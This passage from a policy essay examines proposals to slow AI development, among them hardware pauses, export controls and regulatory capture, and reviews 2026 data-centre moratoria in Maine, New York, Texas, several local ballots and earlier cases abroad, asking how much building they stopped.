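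Buterin accepts that defence may not be ready in time. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he proposed legal liability for AI harms and, if that wasn't enough, a "soft pause" in which governments could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need weekly authorisation from several international bodies to keep running. His last resort is therefore a stronger brake than Amodei's, but manufacturers would have to build the controls into the hardware years before anyone knew whether the emergency would come.

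### What if rivals won't slow down?

Most accelerationists, and many people who take the danger seriously, object that a careful country would lose to a careless one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause partly for this reason. He calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues that authoritarian states must not reach advanced AI first.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two rivals would both be better off if both slowed down, but both race because each does better by racing, whatever the other does. The description fits if the winner gets the benefits and others bear most of the danger, but not if a careless winner loses control along with everyone else. In that case, racing alone is worse for the racer than both slowing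 down, and each side would slow down if it trusted the other to do the same. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of it. If the other labs and governments agree, they mainly need assurance that their rivals will slow down too, but any that think the danger is exaggerated need penalties.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic has postponed its next one. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. It also gives Amodei's estimate that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

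That lead limits how long the United States could slow down without falling behind. If a lab produced two much stronger models a year, Amodei's waiting periods would add up to four to six months annually. Ordinary research would continue during them, so the true delay would be shorter. Even if the waiting periods counted in full and Chinese labs didn't slow at all, the lead would last between one and three years. That time would be worth having, but a slowdown by one country can't be a permanent solution.

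Chinese progress may also depend partly on American progress. Companies that are behind can learn from published methods and train their models on the leaders' outputs, which is much cheaper than discovering everything themselves. If the leaders slow down, there is less to copy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is far more worried about AI than Amodei, doubts that China would then advance the frontier much on its own. He wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. Amodei's other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would apply even then, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation for that belief.

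Control over chips is the main practical reply to the race objection, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Tarun Chhabra, testifying to the Senate for Anthropic in December 2025 in favor of tighter export rules, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within America's control that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). Anthropic has also described two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which Chinese labs are close behind. It says the outcome depends largely on how strictly America limits China's access to computing power. Anthropic would profit from weaker competitors, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the physical facts about chipmaking don't depend on its motives.

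Export controls conflict with cooperation, because a Chinese official may see an offer to slow down together as one more way to keep China behind, especially if it comes from a company that also asks for the controls. But the controls could also make Chinese leaders more willing to bargain, if they expected to lose an unlimited race. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic's idea is a conditional pause in which well-funded labs in several countries would stop together under effective checks. The analysis concludes that both the United States and China would have to take part. The two sides therefore agree about the form of a workable deal, whatever they think of each other's reasons.

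The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that generally favours faster innovation, wants the US to use its existing talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying them. Large training runs are relatively easy to check because the thousands of chips and the power they need are hard to hide. A rule about what a company does with a finished model is much harder to check from outside, so Amodei's waiting period would need evaluators inside the labs. The Chinese government would have to let them into Chinese labs too, and it might regard them as spies.

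Counting chips also becomes less useful over time. If better algorithms let the same computing power do about three times as much each year, a treaty with a fixed computing cap would allow about nine times as much after two years. To hold capability steady, the countries would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year or base it on tests of what the models can do. Miotti's answer to the China problem is a ban backed by bilateral agreements and deterrence against violators. His narrower target helps, but a country would still have to know that a secret project was heading towards superintelligence before it could deter the project.

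### Would the leading labs write the rules for themselves?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made this charge within hours of Amodei's essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that regulation would let labs rich enough to employ "armies of lawyers" write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also objected that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off.

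His first argument is weaker than it looks. A rule that applies only to frontier models costs a video start-up nothing, and Lawfare, a law and national-security publication, notes that Amodei repeatedly says rules should spare smaller companies that aren't at the frontier. The burden would fall on a company trying to join the leaders, but training a frontier model already costs so much that hiring a few hundred more staff for audits would rarely stop it. Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws and let courts hold companies liable for carelessness even when they comply with the rules. A company hoping to capture its regulator would more likely ask for one weak federal law that overrode everything else.

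Regulatory capture is more likely to occur in enforcement. Mowshowitz doubts that risk reports would restrain a company determined to game them, and he says the labs have already somewhat scaled back their promise of employee-like access for evaluators to protect trade secrets. The labs know far more about their models than any agency does, so officials will depend on them for staff and advice. The usual remedies are public reports, evaluators whom the labs neither choose nor pay, and a legislature that can see what the agency decided and why.

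The labs can't avoid this problem by making an agreement among themselves. Competitors who jointly decide to release fewer products may break antitrust law, which exists to stop companies from restricting supply and raising prices. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) suggest ways to reduce that risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, but Amodei says some of the most useful kinds of coordination would need government support. Le Pogam's second argument is therefore stronger, since any slowdown that binds all the labs needs an official with the power to enforce it. Amodei would require the agency to follow clear procedures before it blocks a model, and a right to a quick appeal would improve his proposal.

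## What happened when governments paused data centres?

Amodei's plan needs a federal agency that Congress hasn't created, but American states and towns can already deny permits to data centres, and many did in 2026. Few of the officials responsible were trying to slow AI itself. However, large models need buildings, power and cooling, so the pauses are the closest thing so far to a test of slowing AI by restricting its physical infrastructure.

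### Three earlier pauses

Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving data centres in July 2019 because the buildings were using land and grid capacity that the two councils wanted for other things. They limited the pause to one year, used the time to write rules on where data centres could go and how much power they could use, and then resumed approvals. In February 2022 the Dutch government halted new sites above 10 hectares and 70 megawatts for nine months. It later made that restriction permanent outside two northern areas.

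Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 without saying when it would start again. Existing ones used about 7% of the country's electricity. In 2022 the government invited new proposals through a competition that favoured efficient designs, and in 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four operators. This is close to what de Saille and Medvecky had in mind, because officials paused approvals, decided which projects were worth having, and let a few go ahead.

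Ireland's grid operator indicated around the start of 2022 that it didn't expect to connect more data centres near Dublin until about 2028, though the country never declared a moratorium. In December 2025 the energy regulator reopened a route to connection, mainly for large sites that bring generation or storage to match their own demand. Data centres' electricity use kept growing despite the pause because sites that already had contracts used more of their contracted capacity. Their share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024.

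### Maine's bill and the mill in Jay

In April 2026 Maine's legislature became the first in the United States to pass a statewide moratorium on large data centres. The bill, LD 307, would have barred state agencies and towns until 1 November 2027 from approving any data centre of 20 megawatts or more, roughly the power that 16,000 American homes use. A council of officials and energy experts would have recommended rules in the meantime. The House passed the bill by 79 to 62 and the Senate by 21 to 13, according to JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US*.

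Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April, although she supported a pause. She objected that legislators hadn't exempted a $550 million data centre planned for a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. In her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, she said she expected the project to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. That is at most $5.5 million of investment per permanent job, but the mill had once provided about 22% of the town's tax base and earlier plans to reuse it had failed. The bill had passed with less than two-thirds of the vote in both chambers, and the veto stood.

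Emails obtained by the *Bangor Daily News* show that the developer had asked for local letters of support to give Mills "cover" for the veto (O'Connor, 2026, *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'*). The letters may still have been sincere, since the town had worked on the project for two years.

Maine gave up a statewide pause for a data centre project that could not start on time anyway. Seven weeks after the veto, the company that was going to run the data centre pulled out, and NHPR's *Developer halts plans for data center at former Jay paper mill* (2026) described the project as on hold. In November the mill's owner filed new paperwork and named the same company as its intended partner, according to WSHU's *Former Jay paper mill again eyed for data center* (2026).

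Mills set up an advisory council by executive order, and it must report by 29 January 2027. She also signed a law that excludes data centres from the state's business tax incentives. The Jay developer says it has tried to follow the council's draft recommendations, so the council seems to have had some influence even without a moratorium.

### New York's pause without a date

New York's legislators first proposed a three-year moratorium, then passed a one-year version in early June, also with a threshold of 20 megawatts. They ordered a study of data centres' effects, but according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research centre in Albany, the final report would be due no sooner than 18 months after the bill became law. The pause could therefore have ended before the research that justified it was finished.

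Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign the bill. In May she had ruled out "a flat-out moratorium", but on 14 July she issued her own, Executive Order 62, which made New York the first state with a pause in force. Its terms, as set out in Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), are narrower than the legislature's:

- It covers data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more.
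- The state's environment department holds back only discretionary permits, the kind that officials can refuse on judgement.
- Projects with a complete application before 14 July can continue, as can those that need only local approval.
- Data centres mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research are exempt.
- The pause ends when another department finishes an environmental impact statement on the whole industry.

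Hochul expects that to take about a year, but the order has no deadline. Her stated reason is that ordinary New Yorkers shouldn't pay for grid upgrades that large customers need. By May, data centre companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of demand to the state's grid, including more than 8 gigawatts in 2025 alone.

The order's remedy fits its reason fairly well, since it also set up a group to work out who should pay for connections. The group's findings could lead to separate electricity rates for data centres. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, a law firm's briefing, suggests that such rates may matter more than the pause in the long run. The condition for ending the pause is weaker. The pause ends when officials finish a study, whatever it finds, so a governor who wanted a longer pause could let the study run late.

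The industry could accept the governor's position. Julie Samuels, who heads Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, called it "pretty moderate" and preferred it to the legislature's bill, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). It would also have little effect on a developer with a 49-megawatt design.

### Texas and the review that ended early

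Texas formally went further. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had welcomed the industry, stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid until its operator, ERCOT, and the state's utility regulator had audited them. On 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator not to issue permits for data centres until ERCOT had completed its review.

The regulator struggled to comply. In October two campaign groups noticed that some construction permits were still going through. Staff suspended those permits, shut down the automated filing system and asked for applications on paper.

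Abbott lost his re-election on 3 November. Later that month his office told the regulator that ERCOT had finished gathering information on effects on communities, and the regulator resumed environmental permitting for data centres, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune story. ERCOT had heard from 93% of 465 projects, but it won't present its findings until 10 December. One of the first permits was for SpaceX's planned $24 billion data centre at Starbase, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

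This pause had a stated reason and a condition for resuming that looked stricter than New York's. But Abbott both set the condition and could decide when ERCOT had met it. He apparently counted collecting the answers as completing the review, and permits resumed before the public had seen any of them. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised an immediate moratorium when she takes office in January, to last until legislators pass stricter rules.

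### Rules without a pause, and a pause for the whole country

Some states chose to regulate data centres rather than pause them. On 18 August Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania ordered developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure, get local approval before receiving state permits, and meet environmental and transparency standards, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). California took a similar approach in September, with seven laws and no pause. Such rules can deal with higher bills as well as a moratorium can, and they don't need an end date. But officials have to know what rules they want, and a pause is partly meant to give them time to work that out.

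Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a pause for the whole United States. Under the bill they announced in March, set out in Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), building would stop at once and resume only when national safeguards ensure three things:

1. AI is safe and effective, and companies can't release products that threaten health, privacy, civil rights or humanity's future.
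2. Workers share in the economic gains, not just the owners of technology companies.
3. AI doesn't raise electricity or utility prices, harm communities or destroy the environment.

The first condition could work if the law named someone to judge it. The third could be nearly impossible to meet if officials read it literally, because almost any large new customer raises prices somewhere. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez set no time limit, so an impossible condition would turn the pause into a ban. The bill has little chance of becoming law while Trump can veto it.

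### The ballots of November 2026

On 3 November voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and backed new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts run as high as 47 measures. All of these counts list a single defeat, but at least two measures failed. Voters in North Berwick, Maine, voted 1,698 to 738 against a ban on data centres larger than 25,000 square feet, according to Budion's *Several Maine towns approve data center moratoriums on local ballots*. The industry's better-known victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, where residents turned down a requirement for public hearings before the council approves very large projects.

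Many data-centre measures apply only above a threshold, often 25 megawatts, or for a short period, such as the 180-day moratoria chosen by Peru and Wells, two other towns in Maine. State law also often protects projects that already have approval. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) therefore overstates the results when it says that everywhere except Harwood, voters banned construction or halted all planned facilities. At the stricter end, voters in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned data centres outright, by 76% and 77%. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

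The terms of all these pauses differ most in how they end:

| Pause | Main reason | Time limit | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, 2019 | Land and grid capacity | One year | New planning rules |
| Singapore, 2019 | Electricity and land | None announced | Efficiency standards for new sites |
| Maine's LD 307 (vetoed) | Electricity prices and the environment | November 2027 | The date |
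| New York, 2026 | Cost of grid upgrades | None | A finished impact statement |
| Texas permits, 2026 | Effects on the grid and communities | None | A finished review |
| Federal bill | AI safety, workers, bills, environment | None | Three national safeguards |
| Typical town moratorium | Power, size of sites, local control | About 180 days | The date |

Setting only an end date guarantees that a pause will end, but not that anyone will have learned anything by then. If the pause depends only on a condition, it can drag on, or an official can declare the condition met too soon. Some of the state bills that haven't passed combine a date with a condition. Minnesota's would last until the utility commission delivers a full report, and at least until July 2027. Virginia's would end when the grid has met all outstanding connection requests, or in July 2028 at the latest. Amsterdam's councils set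 only a date, which worked because they used the year to write the rules. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) similarly argues that American pauses can work only if officials spend the time gathering data and making it public.

### What did supporters want?

Electricity bills come up more than anything else. An organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida told Mother Jones that people raised bills and data centres at almost every door. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports an Ohio poll in which 55% of adults opposed data centres in their communities. The professor who runs the institute behind the poll said that worries about bills and the grid were equally strong in cities, suburbs and farming areas. Gallup's respondents gave more weight to the environment and quality of life, which 72% cited in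 a March survey. *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, is the source for that figure and was published by a campaigning outlet.

Opposition to data centres is broad, but it's less clear how much people care. In New York, voters backed Hochul's moratorium by two to one, yet only 2% of likely voters named AI data centres as the most important issue in the race for governor. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The two questions measure different things, since a voter can have several major factors but only one most important issue. The exit poll also combines AI with data centres, so it doesn't separate voters worried about losing their jobs to AI from those worried about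 their water supply.

Campaign groups give longer lists of reasons. NY Renews (2026), a coalition that backed the New York bill, cited fresh water, air pollution, threats to jobs and higher bills, and complained that working people get little in return. Food & Water Watch's *NY Legislators Introduce Strongest Data Center Moratorium Bill in the Country* adds electronic waste from the rapid replacement of equipment, which would take up some of the state's scarce landfill space. In Memphis, Black-led groups that opposed xAI's data centre wanted protection from pollution and a say in whether such sites are built at all.

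An advocate of degrowth would agree with most of this, and McQuillan's decomputing explicitly links degrowth to resistance to data centres. But the politicians who imposed or proposed these pauses argue from different premises. Hochul's office, in *Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, presents the pause alongside her efforts to make New York a leader in AI. Mills wanted to pause data centres in general but still build one in a town that needed the tax revenue. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez expect AI to bring economic gains and want workers to share them.

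Concern about electricity bills can conflict with degrowth. A household that wants cheaper electricity would be satisfied if a data centre paid for its own gas plant, but the plant would still add to the economy's use of energy and materials. If Pennsylvania's rules keep bills down, part of the opposition may fade while the resource use continues.

### How much building did the pauses stop?

The pauses have stopped very little construction so far. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared active moratoria with the records of thousands of projects and found that only three, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to open late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). New York's pause accounts for 0.8 gigawatts of that. The firm expects the US to add 38 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, so the delayed projects amount to about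 6% of a year's building.

Most moratoria fail to delay data centres because a pause works only if it covers the site at the right time and the developer has no way around it. A pause usually doesn't affect a project that already has its permits, and a short one may expire before the developer needs the next approval. Michigan had 45 local moratoria in force, but they affected almost no planned capacity. Brownsville's moratorium doesn't apply to SpaceX's site in Texas because the city had removed that land from its limits. A township in Pennsylvania did delay a project by acting before the developer, NorthPoint, had filed for a special exception. NorthPoint is now waiting until next year.

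Other figures sound much larger. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $98 billion of projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between March and June 2025, up from $64 billion in roughly the previous ten months. The $98 billion total, reported in Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025), covers eight blocked projects and nine delayed ones, and includes the full value of each delayed project. It also covers all kinds of opposition, whereas SemiAnalysis looked only at moratoria and whether they changed the opening date. If a developer already has to wait two years for a transformer, a 180-day pause within those two years adds to Data Center Watch's count but not to SemiAnalysis's.

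Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 opened late, while the research firm Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations. No state had a moratorium at the time, so developers already face plenty of delay without political intervention.

The effect could grow. SemiAnalysis leaves the Texas permit pause out of its audit, and says it would worry about a strict statewide moratorium that also covered sites with their own power. Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that moratoria could delay up to 45% of planned American data centres, and quotes a consultant who says 26% of planned capacity is in states whose new governors intend an immediate halt. But the consultant's total for planned capacity is 633 gigawatts, more than average US electricity demand. Developers often file for several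 sites and build one, so most of that capacity won't be built whatever the governors do.

There is little evidence yet on the financial effects of these pauses. One trade headline in July put the development halted in New York at $10 billion, but any project that resumes next year will only have been delayed. New York's order is less than five months old, too recent for any effect to show up in electricity bills. A pause can't remove costs that customers already pay. At best, it stops new data centres from adding to them until regulators decide who should pay. Owners of finished data centres and fully approved sites may already be gaining. The National Law Review expects these properties to command higher rents because they face less new competition.

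### Do the data centres just go somewhere else?

"The data centers will get built," the analyst Holger Mueller says in IT Brew's *Data center moratoriums are sweeping the nation*. If one state refuses them, he expects them to go to another state, Canada or Mexico. Critics of Maine's LD 307 made the same argument. The AI Now Institute, which supports moratoria, also warns that a city or county pause may push construction into a neighbouring area with weaker protections, so it recommends statewide or regional pauses.

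The clearest example is Singapore, where developers went to neighbouring Johor, in Malaysia, while the city-state was turning data centres away. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2021, and by 2024 companies had built, started or committed to more than 1,000. Some would have come anyway, because land and power are cheaper there, but the timing and Johor's closeness to Singapore suggest that the pause diverted a good deal of building. It may also have raised emissions, since Malaysia gets about two-fifths of its electricity from coal and Singapore gets almost none.

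There is less evidence from the United States. The day after the midterms, Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced $15 billion of data centres in Malaysia. The election can't have caused this, because such an investment takes longer than a day to plan, though opposition over the previous year might have contributed. In its share-offering documents, Anthropic mentions spreading its data centres beyond the United States to reduce risk. The consultant behind the 633-gigawatt figure expects companies to look first to friendlier states, federal land or sites with their own power, because services that answer American users need to run fairly close to them. He thinks data centres for training models are more likely to go abroad. Arnold Platz, who runs a Hungarian AI recycling firm and whom Sunnucks also quotes, calls the likely result "diversification, not an exodus".

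SemiAnalysis found delays but no wave of removals, which is also consistent with the objection. If 300 moratoria hardly changed the national forecast, that may be partly because developers had already chosen sites the pauses didn't reach. After a trip through Michigan and Ohio, Archie Hall of *The Economist* guessed that moratoria affect where data centres are built more than whether they are built.

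A pause that only moves a data centre elsewhere achieves some aims and not others. Voters in Urbana who didn't want one near their homes have got what they wanted, even if it goes to the next county. The move doesn't help households whose bills depend on a regional grid, and it cuts emissions only if the new site runs on cleaner power. It does least for people who want to slow AI. The scarcest input limits total computing, and while companies have more possible sites than chips to fill them, a chip that can't go to New York will go to Ohio or Johor and do the same work. Only a pause wide enough to make sites scarcer than chips would slow AI as a whole.

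Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez seem to have anticipated this problem. Their bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, so companies couldn't respond to an American halt by shipping the same chips to Malaysia. The ban would work only while American companies controlled the supply of the best chips. Governments abroad would have to accept American conditions on AI safety, workers' rights and the environment to buy them.
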